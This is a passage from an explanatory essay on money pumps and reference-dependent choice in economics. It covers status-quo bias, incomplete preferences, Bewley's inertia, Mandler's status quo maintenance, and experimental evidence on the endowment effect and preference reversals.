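Masatlioglu and Ok also consider a stronger bias, under which an agent that would choose y from a set of options while holding something else chooses only y from that set when it holds y. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) show in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior* that an agent with this bias cannot cycle. Suppose the candidate has one consistent ranking for each contract she might hold, and would trade A for C, C for B and B for A. Now suppose she holds A and can choose any of the three. She won't keep A, because she prefers C. If she would choose C, the bias requires her to keep C when she holds it,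 but then she prefers B. If she would choose B, the bias requires her to keep B when she holds it, but then she prefers A. No choice is consistent with both the bias and her rankings, so a candidate with this bias cannot have this cycle.

The agent with the rank and salary values is averse to each loss, but it breaks this rule because it does not stick with its own choices. When it holds (1, 3) and is offered all three bundles, it picks (2, 2). Once it holds (2, 2), it picks (3, 1) from the same three, and once it holds (3, 1), it picks (1, 3).

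### The ranking behind any pump-proof agent

Every safe agent so far has had a fixed scale on which its trades never move it down: W for the straight-line agent, ν for the agent with apples and pears, and U in Masatlioglu and Ok's model. *Non-Deteriorating Choice* (Bossert and Sprumont, 2001) proves that any agent whose accepted moves contain no cycle has such a scale.

Their options can be anything, not only bundles of goods. For each choice, we know the available options, the agent's reference point and the option it chose. They call the choices *non-deteriorating* if there is one fixed ranking in which the agent never chooses something below its reference point. The ranking cannot contain ties, because otherwise we could rank everything equally and every agent would pass. They prove that such a ranking exists if and only if no chain of the agent's moves leads back to an option it left.

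If every accepted move goes up a ranking without ties, the agent can never return to an earlier option. Conversely, if there are no cycles, we can rank y above x whenever a chain of accepted moves leads from x to y. No two options then rank above each other, so this is a consistent partial ranking. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one.

The complete ranking need not be unique. Suppose a different collector would exchange the harbour print for either the forest or the portrait, but would never exchange the forest and the portrait for each other. Two rankings fit her choices, one with the forest on top and one with the portrait on top. Every ranking fits the choices of someone who refuses every offer. So the theorem does not show that an agent has a ranking in mind or is trying to reach the top of one.

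A pumped agent doesn't return to exactly what it had, because it has less money. Bossert and Sprumont give an example with two goods in which an agent with the bundle (1, 2) chooses (2, 0), and with (2, 0) chooses (0, 1), leaving it with one unit less of each good. No bundle comes up twice, so the theorem supplies a ranking, but that ranking must put (0, 1) above (1, 2). They therefore prove a second theorem, for finite sets of observations, which gives the condition under which the choices fit a ranking where more is always better. This condition excludes losing sequences like the one above.

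An agent that nobody can pump therefore acts as if it had a single ranking, in which more money is better, and accepted only trades that move it up that ranking. It can still refuse any number of such trades, either because it is attached to what it has or because its preferences are incomplete and it has no view on how two options compare.

### Weaker and stronger conditions

Apesteguia and Ballester order the conditions by how much consistency they require. The weakest one about changing reference points, from Giraud, requires that an agent that would trade y for x does not strictly prefer y once it holds x. This stops the dealer who swaps mugs for chocolate and back. It doesn't stop a cycle of three options, and the agent with the rank and salary values satisfies the condition because it never wants to reverse the trade it has just made.

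Extending Giraud's condition to chains of any length makes it equivalent to Munro and Sugden's weak acyclicity. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, if an agent has one consistent ranking for each reference point, we only need to look for cycles within fixed sets of options. An exploiter therefore gains nothing by showing such an agent different offers at different times.

Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, proposes a stronger requirement, which Apesteguia and Ballester call "no-regret". If an agent that holds y would accept x in exchange, it must prefer x to y from every reference point. This rules out the case where someone makes a choice, gets used to the result and then wishes she had chosen differently. It also rules out cycles, because every step in the chain is also an improvement from the final reference point, and the ranking from that point has no cycles.

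| Condition | What it blocks | An agent that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Giraud's condition | Swapping two things back and forth | The agent with the rank and salary values |
| Weak acyclicity | Circles of any length | The agent with apples and pears |
| No-regret | Circles, and regret about an accepted trade | The straight-line agent with the mug |

The straight-line agent satisfies no-regret because, from any reference point, each unit gained counts for at least its plain value and each unit lost counts for at most λ times its plain value. So any trade the agent would accept with its current holdings as the reference point is also acceptable from every other reference point.

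Sagi shows that a surprising number of theories fail the test, including cumulative prospect theory, the later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory. So do theories in which the agent always wants a little more of something and its preferences vary smoothly around every reference point. The agent with apples and pears is an example. Holding four of each, it will trade them for three apples and six pears, but if it were used to having ten apples and four pears, it would prefer four of each to three apples and six pears. No-regret is therefore a stronger condition than an agent needs to be safe from pumps, since a person can regret a trade from some other reference point without anyone being able to profit from it.

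Another condition requires the agent to end up with the same holdings wherever it starts. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this is compatible with some influence of the reference point, but not with strong status-quo bias. Combining this condition with strong status-quo bias leaves the agent with a single ranking for all purposes and no bias. So if an agent is both biased and pump-proof, its final holdings may depend on its initial ones.

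### Where the climb ends

Munro and Sugden work out where an agent with reference-dependent preferences stops trading. The agent exchanges goods at fixed prices over many periods, and they assume that it judges each trade from its current holdings without foreseeing how its reference point will move. A *resting point* is a set of holdings that the agent, once used to them, would not exchange for anything available. They prove that at least one resting point exists whenever the agent's preferences meet their conditions.

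Suppose the agent with apples and pears starts with one apple and seven pears and can exchange them one for one. It first trades up to about 1.5 apples and stops there, because exchanges become less attractive the further it gets from its usual holdings. Once it is used to 1.5 apples, it trades up to 2.0, then to 2.4. It gradually approaches four of each, the only holdings it would not trade away from at those prices.

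The general result is that trading converges to the set of resting points as long as the agent always takes some worthwhile part of the gains it sees. The proof uses the collection of all bundles the agent could still reach by willing exchanges. Each trade removes some bundles from this collection, and weak acyclicity prevents the agent from getting them back. The collection cannot keep shrinking by significant amounts forever, so the gains from trade must eventually approach zero.

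Weak acyclicity does not guarantee that the agent settles at one resting point. Munro and Sugden say that the agent could keep moving in something close to a cycle, always near some resting point but never stopping. A stronger condition rules this out by also excluding long trips that return arbitrarily close to where they started. Preferences with a kink at the reference point can satisfy this condition.

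Because of the kink, an agent can also easily have several resting points. If mugs trade at $5, which is inside the no-trade band of the agent with the $4 mug, owning a mug and owning none are both resting points. Which one the agent ends up in depends only on whether somebody gave it a mug. An agent that owns a mug keeps it, even though selling at $5 would raise the agent's W by one point.

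## Is keeping what one has a bias or a sound policy?

Whether the owner was mistaken to turn down $5 for her mug depends on why she refused. Kahneman and colleagues would say that the mug became more valuable to her once she owned it, because parting with it now counts as a loss. But her tastes may not have changed. Perhaps she has never known whether she would rather have the mug or $5, and when she can't tell which of two things is better, she keeps the one she has.

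Suppose a woman has a mug and $10. She would sell the mug for no less than $5, and would then pay no more than $2 to get it back. In standard theory, she is indifferent at exactly these prices. The mug with $10 is therefore as good to her as $15 without the mug, which is as good as the mug with $13. But the mug with $10 can't be as good as the mug with $13 if she prefers more money to less. So either her ranking changed when she sold the mug, or it was never complete.

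### A price gap without a change of taste

Being unable to rank two things is different from being indifferent between them. In a blog post, *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst tells them apart by whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. If you are indifferent between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, an extra $10 will make you take the vanilla. If you are torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher, learning that the law school entrance test costs $10 less than you thought will leave you still torn. The economist Michael Mandler, in the introduction to *Economics without Preferences* (2025), adds that exact indifference should be very rare, because the smallest improvement to either option would end it, yet people often can't decide which film to see.

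Dorst supposes that a mug is definitely worth more than $2 and less than $5 to a person, but that nothing settles whether it is worth more than $3 or $4. If a researcher asks the most the person would pay, she says $2, a price she is sure about, and if asked the least she would accept, she says $5.

Mandler describes how an agent could arrive at such prices. The agent finds several complete rankings reasonable and makes a change only if all of them favour it. The ranking that values the mug least therefore sets the buying price, and the one that values it most sets the selling price. Both can be ordinary rankings without loss aversion. Gal, in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, derives the same reluctance to trade without this rule, by assuming that people need a motive to act and that their preferences are fuzzy.

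*Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that the endowment effect comes from caution in acting on incomplete preferences, not from the way people value losses. In the paper's experiment, a smaller gap appeared even among students who imagined choosing between a mug and money without owning either.

### From A to A−

Suppose a student has a place at a law school that comes with a $10 book voucher (A). A− is the same place without the voucher, and B is a place on a philosophy course. She prefers A to A−, but she can't rank B against either, because $10 is too little to settle which career is better.

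A broker offers her B in exchange for A. She has no preference between them and accepts on a whim. Later he offers her A− in exchange for B. She again has no preference and accepts. She now has the law place without the voucher, which she likes less than what she started with, although neither swap went against her preferences.

Someone who trades the mug arbitrarily at any price between $2 and $5 might likewise buy it for $4.90 and sell it back for $2.10, losing $2.80 each round until her money runs out.

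A student who follows status quo maintenance refuses the broker's first offer because she doesn't definitely prefer B to A, so he never gets to offer her A−. If she had started with B, she would have kept it for the same reason. She would still swap A− for A, because A is definitely better. With the mug, she buys at $2 or less and sells at $5 or more, so the pump fails as it did against the loss-averse owner.

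A commenter on Dorst's post objected that arbitrary trades can just as easily lead to something better. A student who starts with A− could swap it for B, and then B for A. That possibility offers little protection if the broker chooses his offers to make a profit. But Dorst accepts that a shop with a standing offer to sell to anyone puts almost no such pressure on its customers, so it matters whether keeping what one has also makes sense without an exploiter.

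The supplement to *Choices Without Preferences* includes simulations of that situation. Pairs of traders received the same random offers over 50 rounds. Each trader held two goods and definitely preferred one good to another only if it was better on two separate attributes. When this rule didn't settle a trade, one trader chose at random and the other refused. Over a million runs, the refusing trader often finished with a definitely better pair of goods, while the random trader finished definitely ahead in only 0.24% of runs. Both could accept definite improvements, but the random trader also traded them away.

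A slightly better policy was to choose at random the first time and then treat that choice as a precedent. A trader following this policy never finished definitely behind the one who refused, and finished definitely ahead in 0.34% of runs. But this result required a perfect memory, whereas an agent that follows status quo maintenance only has to know what it currently holds. When each precedent had a 1% chance of being forgotten in each round, the refusing trader sometimes came out ahead, and at 10% its advantage was large.

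### Why the judgements must be transitive

Mandler defends the policy in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004) and *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). His standard is *outcome rationality*. An agent meets it if its choices don't leave it with something it judges worse than what it could have had, even if those choices violate the usual axioms.

Economists use "preference" both for an agent's judgement of what is better for it and for what the agent chooses. Mandler (2025) argues in *The Rationality of Choice*, the fourth chapter of his book, that neither incomplete judgements nor intransitive choices need harm an agent, though each violates one of the two classical axioms.

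Status quo maintenance accepts every definite improvement, so it is safe only if judgements of definite improvement are transitive. The dean's candidate definitely preferred each new contract to the one she held, so she could have followed the policy exactly and still paid $60 to get her original contract back. If her judgements had been transitive, any series of accepted trades would have left her with something definitely better than what she had at the start.

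The policy therefore protects an agent that can't rank some options, but not one whose definite preferences are cyclic. Mandler assumes that people's judgements are transitive so that he can study the effects of incompleteness alone. He doesn't claim that they are.

Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that even this is more than rationality requires. Once preferences can be incomplete, they need only satisfy a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, under which an agent must not strictly prefer y to x if a chain of its preferences leads from x down to y. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C may then have no view about how A compares with C, but it may not prefer C to A. This blocks a pump, because the pump needs that last preference to complete the cycle. Such an agent could still behave oddly. If it held C, it would refuse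 to trade it for A, but it would trade C for B and then B for A. Bossert and Sprumont's theorem similarly requires only that the agent's accepted moves contain no cycle.

Choices can look intransitive even when the judgements behind them are not. The student keeps A when offered B, and keeps B when offered A. An economist who infers preferences from choices will conclude that she is indifferent between A and B, and by the same reasoning between B and A−. She should then be indifferent between A and A−, but she always takes A. Mandler argues that the economist has mistaken her refusals to trade for judgements of indifference. These refusals produce the apparent inconsistency, but they also keep her from ending up with A−.

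Mandler also makes the stronger claim that no other way of trading would have left the agent with something definitely better. This is true if the agent can always swap directly to an improvement. But if A is available only to people who hold B, a student with A− who refuses B will miss out on A. Gustafsson goes further and uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

### Bets with unknown odds

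Bewley's 1986 discussion paper *Knightian Decision Theory* had already proposed the same rule for uncertain prospects. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley expressed this distinction by dropping completeness from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. An agent may consider a range of probabilities reasonable, and it prefers one prospect to another only if the first is better under every probability in the range.

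Suppose a ticket pays $100 if regulators approve a new drug. A woman thinks the chance is somewhere between 30% and 60% and can't narrow it down. If she cares only about the average payoff, the ticket is worth somewhere between $30 and $60 to her. At $45, buying it is neither better nor worse than not buying it.

Her preferences therefore don't determine what she should do at $45. Bewley settles this by adding the *inertia assumption* that there is a status quo and that an agent accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. The central problem of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to make this idea precise and defend its rationality.

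Part of the defence of inertia is that it protects the woman from a money pump. If she bought the ticket at $55 and later sold it at $35, she would lose $20 whatever the regulators decided. With inertia, she buys only below $30 and sells only above $60. This reluctance to trade differs from loss aversion. If she learned that the chance was exactly 45%, her no-trade band would shrink to a single price, while a loss-averse owner would still ask for more than a buyer would pay.

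### An argument about better and worse

The policy also plays a part in a philosophical dispute about value. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Their main type of argument uses a long series of options, such as a year of agony, two years of slightly milder pain, four years of pain that is milder again, and so on up to an extremely long life with a faint headache. Each step seems to make things worse, because the pain lasts twice as long and is hardly any milder. Yet many people would choose the headache over the agony.

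Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, thinks that accepting this conclusion would very likely lead to scepticism about practical reason, because if "better than" ran in a circle, a person who always moved to the better option would never stop. He suggests instead that rational agents may regard some options as incommensurate in value, and will sensibly keep what they have when they face such a pair. If at least one neighbouring pair in the series is incommensurate, that step doesn't make things worse, and the chain from the agony to the headache breaks there. "Better than" can then be transitive but incomplete.

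The series is persuasive because every comparison between neighbours looks easy. Handfield has to say that at least one of them isn't, and the difficulty is finding which one. Status quo maintenance doesn't help him show that any of these comparisons is hard. It helps with a different worry, that someone who accepted incommensurate options would be open to the trades that took the student from A to A−.

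### What depends on the explanation

When preferences change with ownership, it is hard to say whether the mug's owner was right to refuse $5. She was right by the ranking she has as an owner, which treats losing the mug as losing $8, but wrong by the ranking she would have had without it, which values the mug at $4. Mandler objects that economists who explain her behaviour this way treat one person with different endowments as distinct agents, so nobody can judge whether her decisions make her better or worse off. If her preferences are instead fixed but incomplete, there is only one set of judgements to consult, and by those she neither gained nor lost by keeping the mug.

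The explanations also lead to different expectations about whether the behaviour will last. Economists usually expect people to give up habits that leave them worse off. If refusing to trade causes the agent no loss that it can identify, learning gives it no reason to stop, and Mandler thinks economists should stop trying to find out whether status-quo bias fades when people have time to reflect. Dorst notes that people who regularly trade a type of item show a smaller endowment effect. He takes this as a sign that practice makes their values more precise, which would leave fewer options they can't rank.

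Mandler also argues that allowing a separate preference for every occasion makes a theory almost impossible to refute. The complaint is fair against theories that let rankings vary freely, since Blow and Crawford found that such models can fit virtually any demand data. It is weaker against Munro and Sugden's agent with apples and pears, because we can measure the long-run utility the agent forgoes when it refuses a beneficial trade.

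Incomplete preferences have a similar problem. Whenever someone refuses a trade, a defender can say that the person could not rank the two options, and Mandler accepts that decisions need not reveal preferences. But the theory still rules out some behaviour, because one set of judgements has to explain all of a person's choices over time. If the student swaps law for philosophy under this policy, she must prefer philosophy. If she later swaps back without learning anything new, the theory is wrong about her.

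### Dependence on the starting point

Two students with identical judgements may hold different places, one A and the other B. If nobody offers either a definite improvement, each will keep her place for good, so an accident or the administrator who assigned the places will have settled which of them becomes a lawyer. This is no defect by the standard of outcome rationality, since neither student has ended up with something definitely worse. But it is strange if the only reason a student can give for becoming a lawyer is that someone once put her on the list for law.

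Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, defends attachment to the status quo on grounds other than avoiding exploitation. He argues that the bias is fully rational in some cases, and discusses the view that people have reason to favour valuable things that already exist. On this view, a family might reasonably keep an old house instead of replacing it with a slightly finer one. The argument is stronger for old houses than for a mug someone has just received in an experiment. It also gives the owner a reason to prefer what she has, whereas Mandler's policy is for people who have no preference.

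### When nothing is yet held

A student who holds neither place gets no guidance from status quo maintenance. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, keeps Bewley and Mandler's rule for choices with a relevant status quo and adds another for choices without one. The agent picks an option if nothing available is better than it and it is better than at least one other option. The student would choose A from A, A− and B, because A is better than A− and B is better than neither of the others. If a worse philosophy place replaced A−, the worse law place, she would choose B. Someone who controls the menu could therefore steer her by adding a decoy, though he couldn't take anything from her. Gerasimou designed the rule partly to explain experiments in which decoys have this effect.

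If the choice is only between A and B, the rule has nothing to work with. Gerasimou studies one version in which the agent may then take either option and another in which it takes neither. Putting off a choice can be costly. In his example, a consumer who can't decide between two insurance policies stays uninsured. (Experiments that let people postpone a choice can still be useful, as Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues suggest, for separating hesitation from genuine irrationality.)

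If being uninsured counts as the status quo and both policies are definitely better, status quo maintenance requires the consumer to buy one but doesn't determine which. She can pick arbitrarily without harm, because she gives up only something she definitely likes less. Once she has a policy, she can go back to refusing anything that isn't a definite improvement.

Masatlioglu and Ok fill the gap with their scale U. A student who held neither place would follow U, but a place she already held would limit which options she considered. Masatlioglu and Ok show that under the stronger form of status-quo bias, this limit works like a list of criteria, and she would leave her place only for an option that did well enough on all of them. A student with the law place would refuse philosophy if it did worse than law on even one criterion, such as income.

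A very bad endowment has no effect in this model. If a person has job offers in Boston and San Diego and will be homeless if she refuses both, she chooses as if she had no status quo. Masatlioglu and Ok concede that this is less clear if she already has a job in New York that she is certain to leave, because living in one big East Coast city may affect how she compares Boston with San Diego.

Their model can guide a first choice because the agent always has a ranking to fall back on, but that ranking also makes the agent's refusals harder to defend. Suppose U ranks law above philosophy. A student who holds the philosophy place and refuses law turns down something she would have chosen if she had held neither, and it seems fair to call that a bias. Mandler could reply that U may only record how she picks when she has to pick something, without any judgement that law is better. Her choices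 alone would not settle the matter, because she would pick the same things whether she really preferred law or just habitually broke deadlocks in its favour.

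## Do people really ask more to sell than they would pay?

Reluctance to trade, whether it is a bias or a sound policy, can protect only the people who have it from money pumps. The best-known evidence that people have it comes from Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's 1990 mug markets.

### Mugs, tokens and chocolate

The first market took place in a law and economics class of 44 students at Cornell University. The experimenters gave every other student a mug that the campus bookstore sold for $6. Each owner marked on a list of prices the ones at which they would sell, and each of the other students marked the ones at which they would buy. The experimenters then announced the price at which supply met demand.

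The experimenters gave out mugs by seat, so the owners had no reason to like mugs more than the others did. If ownership made no difference, about half of the people who valued mugs most would have started without one, and half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. The same students had just traded tokens with set cash values, and over three markets they made the 33 trades that theory predicted. They made only a fifth of the predicted trades with mugs and 41% with boxed pens. The experimenters ran four markets for each good, any of which could count, and trade did not increase with practice.

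Owners might have asked for high prices to push up the market price. To test this, the experimenters ran another experiment in which they drew the price at random, so nobody could influence it and people did best by answering honestly. The median owner still asked $5.75, and the median buyer offered $2.25.

They also had students bargain in pairs. One student owned a chocolate bar, and the other had a ticket worth $3 to its holder and $5 to the partner. Most pairs agreed on a price for the ticket, so they could evidently bargain. Few pairs then agreed on a price for the chocolate, although the potential buyers had just made about $3 more from the tickets than the owners had.

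| What the students traded | Trades predicted | Trades made |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, first class | 33 | 33 |
| Mugs, price drawn at random | 14.5 | 6 |
| Mugs, with a third group of choosers | 12.5 | 3 |
| The same, with price tags left on | 19 | 1 |
| Tickets, bargaining in pairs | 35 | 29 |
| Chocolate bars, bargaining in pairs | 17.5 | 7 |

Comparing owners with choosers, who picked between a mug and cash, helps to rule out wealth as the explanation. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, yet the typical owner valued the mug at least twice as highly as the typical chooser.

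Knetsch's 1989 experiment with mugs and chocolate involved no money. In the class that started with mugs, 89% kept them, and in the class that started with chocolate, 90% kept it. In a third class, which chose between the two, 56% took the mug.

### The average and the individual

Each student in the mug markets was either a buyer or a seller, so the results compare groups. Suppose half of a class would pay $1 for a mug and ask $10 for it, while the other half would pay $6 and ask $4. On average, the class would pay $3.50 and ask $7, which looks like an ordinary endowment effect. But a dealer could repeatedly sell a mug to anyone in the second half for $6 and buy it back for $4.

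Knetsch's results limit how many people could be pumped by simple swaps. A victim would have to be willing to trade a mug for chocolate and also chocolate for a mug. Only 11% of one class made the first trade, and 10% of another class made the second. If the classes were alike, at most about one student in ten would have made both.

We need selling and buying prices from the same person. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, 2023) collected both in four surveys covering 4,000 American adults. One of their lottery tickets had an even chance of paying about $10 or nothing. Each participant said at which prices they would sell the ticket if they owned it and, in a separate part of the survey, at which prices they would buy it. The researchers paid participants according to randomly selected answers, so they could lose money by answering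 carelessly.

On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68% to buy it. Of these people, 58% asked more than they would pay, 12% gave the same price for both, and 30% would have paid more than they would accept. A dealer could pump this last group with two trades, without identifying them first. If he offered everyone a ticket at $5 and offered to buy it back at $4, only people in this group would accept both offers.

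The true share of people with a reversed gap may be smaller. The price lists show only that a person's price lies between two rows, and Chapman and colleagues used the midpoint. Under other assumptions, the share falls to as little as 15%. Some of those people may also have made a mistake or changed their minds between the two parts of the survey. But random mistakes can't explain all the reversed gaps, because someone with a reversed gap for one ticket had a 65% chance of having one for the other ticket too.

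The surveys also show why reversed gaps are fairly common. If both prices came from one underlying value, as in the simple model of loss aversion, we might expect people who would pay more to also ask more. But the two prices were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. Noise doesn't seem to be the reason, since people's answers were quite consistent across the two tickets. With so little relation between the two prices, the buying price will sometimes be higher.

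This may be less true of ordinary goods. In *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, Weaver and Frederick asked 40 students for their buying and selling prices for two chocolate bars and found correlations of 0.52 and 0.73 between the two prices. They cite similar figures from earlier work. The students gave all their prices in one sitting, which may have helped them stay consistent. Among the American adults, the 5% who scored highest on a short intelligence test also had a clearly positive correlation of 0.32.

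### Does loss aversion explain the gap?

If people ask more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay for it because they hate losses, those who hate losses most should have the largest gaps between the two prices. Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion separately, for example by asking how large a loss a person would risk for an even chance of winning $5. They used lottery tickets partly because a person might feel differently about losing a mug than about losing money, and the tickets and bets both involve only money.

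None of their three measures of loss aversion had the predicted relation to the gap, and one had the opposite relation. Of 150 comparisons across subgroups, 6 showed a significant positive relation and 20 a significant negative one. The positive results came mainly from people with very high test scores and from university students, which may be why an earlier study of Brown University students, by two of the same researchers, found the predicted relation.

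Other studies give conflicting results for the general population. One German study found that people who were more loss-averse about gambles also had a larger endowment effect for a physical object, but a later survey of a representative German sample found no relation. Loss aversion may therefore explain some of the reluctance to sell mugs. It does not seem to explain the gap for lottery tickets, and it cannot explain a reversed gap.

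### Fear of a bad deal

Weaver and Frederick think that most owners are trying to avoid a bad deal. Suppose a mug is worth $1 to you and you believe that shops charge $3. You won't pay more than $1 to buy it, but you would feel cheated if you sold it for $1, so you ask for more. The gap between your buying and selling prices depends on how far your own value is from a *reference price*, which is usually the market price.

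Researchers tested whether the gap between selling and buying prices depends on the reference price. They truthfully told some participants that a theatre sold a box of candy for $4, and others that a discount store sold it for $1.49. With the theatre price, owners asked $2.88 on average and buyers offered $1.54. With the store price, owners asked $1.58 and buyers offered $1.20, a gap small enough to be due to chance. For mechanical pencils with a 79-cent sticker, owners asked 82 cents on average and buyers offered 92 cents, a difference that could also be due to chance.

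Simmons (2015), in *A Better Explanation Of The Endowment Effect*, found the theory convincing and asked people who had given a higher selling price to explain it. At least one reason about avoiding a bad deal appealed to 82.5% of them, and at least one about loss aversion appealed to 18.8%. He describes his study as much inferior to Weaver and Frederick's, and people may not know why they set the prices they do. Weaver and Frederick also cite evidence for attachment, from a 1998 experiment in which people who had owned a mug for 20 minutes asked more for it than people who had just received one. They conclude that their theory should supplement loss aversion, not replace it.

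In their model, a dealer cannot money-pump someone with a single good. A high reference price can make an owner ask more than the good is worth to them, and a low one can make a buyer offer less, but neither makes anyone pay too much or sell for too little. Mentioning the theatre price when selling the candy and the store price when buying it back wouldn't help the dealer. Going by the averages, he would sell at $1.54 and buy back at $1.58, losing four cents.

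But the model leaves out the possibility that a high price tag makes people think a product is better, or that people enjoy a bargain enough to pay more than the product is worth to them. If either effect were strong, the dealer could gain by showing a high price when selling the product and a low one when buying it back. Weaver and Frederick think the pleasure of a bargain is weak.

Reference prices are more useful to a dealer when the customer's tastes are circular, as the print collector's are. Weaver and Frederick gave people either highlighter pens or cable straps and offered to swap one for the other. When stickers priced both at about $4, people tended to keep what they had. When the stickers showed about $1, 49% swapped, close to the half we would expect if people had no attachment to their items. If the collector's reluctance to trade comes from the same fear of a bad deal, putting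 low prices on the prints would reduce the premium she demands and leave her open to a dealer who exploits her circular tastes.

### Unclear values and unfamiliar risks

Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in either Denver or Philadelphia and being able to swap it, with almost no effort, for one minted in the other city. More than 85% chose to keep their coin. Loss aversion does little to explain this, since nobody loses anything by exchanging one quarter for another. Gal thinks people keep what they have because they lack a motive to change it.

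Gal supposes that any sum between about $3 and $7 might feel neither clearly better nor clearly worse than a mug, which gives the mug's owner the same protection against money pumps as status quo maintenance. The vaguer the owner's values, the more a dealer must pay to overcome this protection. The dealer would have to offer more than $7 for the mug, but a quarter and a penny should be enough to get a quarter, because they are clearly better than the quarter alone.

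One experiment suggests that vagueness does not fully explain the gap. In 1994, Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked people for the range of prices they were unsure about paying and the range they were unsure about accepting. If vagueness produced the gap, the ranges should have overlapped, but the buying range tended to lie well below the selling range. Gal replies that being unsure of one's price is different from having no clear preference between two things.

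Vagueness doesn't explain the 30% with a reversed gap either. Chapman and colleagues mention a version of the theory that could, in which people act on the most favourable estimate instead of the most cautious one. Someone who thinks a ticket is worth between $2 and $5 would then buy it for $5 and sell it for $2, which makes them easy to pump even though their values are the same as a cautious owner's.

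Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, looked for the bias in choices between gambles. One gamble paid $10 if a chip drawn from a bag was white and $4 if it was black. Some students knew that the bag held 50 chips of each colour. For others, the mix was *ambiguous*, meaning that the odds were unknown. Each student first chose between this gamble and various others without owning any of them. After receiving the gamble, each student then decided whether to give it up for the same alternatives.

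Owning the gamble made students clearly more likely to choose it only when the odds were known for one gamble and unknown for the other. Loss aversion predicts a bias in every version of the experiment, while Bewley's theory predicts one whenever odds are unknown, including when they are unknown for both gambles. Maltz and Romagnoli conjecture that people hesitate when options are of different kinds and therefore hard to compare. Each version had only about 35 students, so the experiment may have missed a small bias between similar gambles.

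If the conjecture is right, a dealer should keep his offers similar to what the customer already has. Even for unlike gambles, the students needed only a 5% or 6% improvement to trade, about 40 cents on a gamble worth $7. That is a much smaller obstacle than the gap for mugs.

### Experiments that pumped people

The best opportunity for a money pump in the laboratory is *preference reversal*, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported in 1968. People choose between a fairly safe bet with a small prize and a risky bet with a large one, and put a price on each. Many choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one.

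Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview in which Lichtenstein showed a student how his prices and choices could lose him points. The risky bet offered 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise lost 150. The safe one offered 35 chances in 36 of winning 400, and otherwise lost 100. The student had priced them at 550 and 400 points, but always chose the safe one. He agreed that he should pay 550 points for the risky bet, swap it for the safe one, and sell that for 401. This left him with neither bet and 149 points fewer. He saw the problem at once, laughed, and asked how many times they were going to go through it. But he did not want to lower his price for the risky bet to 399, and he insisted he would still be happier playing the safe one.

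Lichtenstein had treated the student's price of 550 points for the risky bet as the price he would pay, but later in the interview the student described it as the price at which he would sell. If 550 was his selling price, he may have been willing to pay much less, and the pump might have failed. The pump works only if he would pay more for the risky bet than the 400 points he would accept for the safe one, so his selling price must be less than 1.375 times his buying price.

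If the ratio were at least 2, as it typically is for mugs, the student would pay at most 275 points for the risky bet and then sell the safe one for at least 400, so the experimenter would lose at least 125 points a round. The gap is smaller for lottery tickets, with a median ratio of 1.18 in Chapman and colleagues' surveys. At that ratio, the student would pay up to 466 points and lose about 66 each round. A typical gap for lottery tickets would therefore cut the student's loss by more than half but not prevent it, unless he also became reluctant to swap the risky bet once he had it.

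Experiments with real losses do not show whether people would have refused the losing trades. Work on the subject goes back at least to *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985). In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) compelled participants to make the losing trades whenever their choices and prices were inconsistent. Each bet had one stated value, and the cycle required the participant to buy one bet and sell the other at those values. This design removes the no-trade band, the range of prices at which a person would neither buy nor sell. Someone who would sell a bet for 550 points but pay only 300 for it cannot state both prices or decline the trade.

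These experiments are better evidence about learning. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that Chu and Chu's participants quickly stopped giving answers that could be exploited, and avoided them in new tasks too. In later experiments by other researchers, the lesson carried over to hypothetical bets about environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Merely explaining a money pump with made-up examples had a similar effect. The main change was that people priced the risky bet lower.

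Loomes and colleagues doubt that people often learn this way outside the laboratory. Shoppers rarely lose money to an obvious pump within minutes of making an inconsistent choice. In the researchers' own repeated markets without pumps, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals persisted. They suggest that people meet obvious pumps mainly in confidence tricks, and that a simple rule probably protects them, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email.

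## Can changing the reference point reopen the pump?

Ignoring unsolicited offers is a sensible rule partly because a salesman chooses how to describe a trade as well as its price, and his description can affect what the customer thinks of as already hers. The dealer with the prints and the broker with the law places never tried this, and their customers compared each offer with what they had. A no-trade band protects people only through that comparison, so an exploiter who can change it may not have to overcome their reluctance to trade.

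### What can move a reference point

An agent is safest if its reference point moves when its holdings move and at no other time. The agent that valued the mug at $4 and counted losses double was like this. It bought the mug for at most $2 and sold it for at least $8, so an exploiter lost at least $6 a round.

The agent's reference point can even lag behind its holdings. Suppose it pays $2 for the mug and, for the next hour, still judges offers as if it had bought nothing. During that hour it still uses one consistent ranking, so it will return the mug only for a refund of at least $2, and the exploiter breaks even at best.

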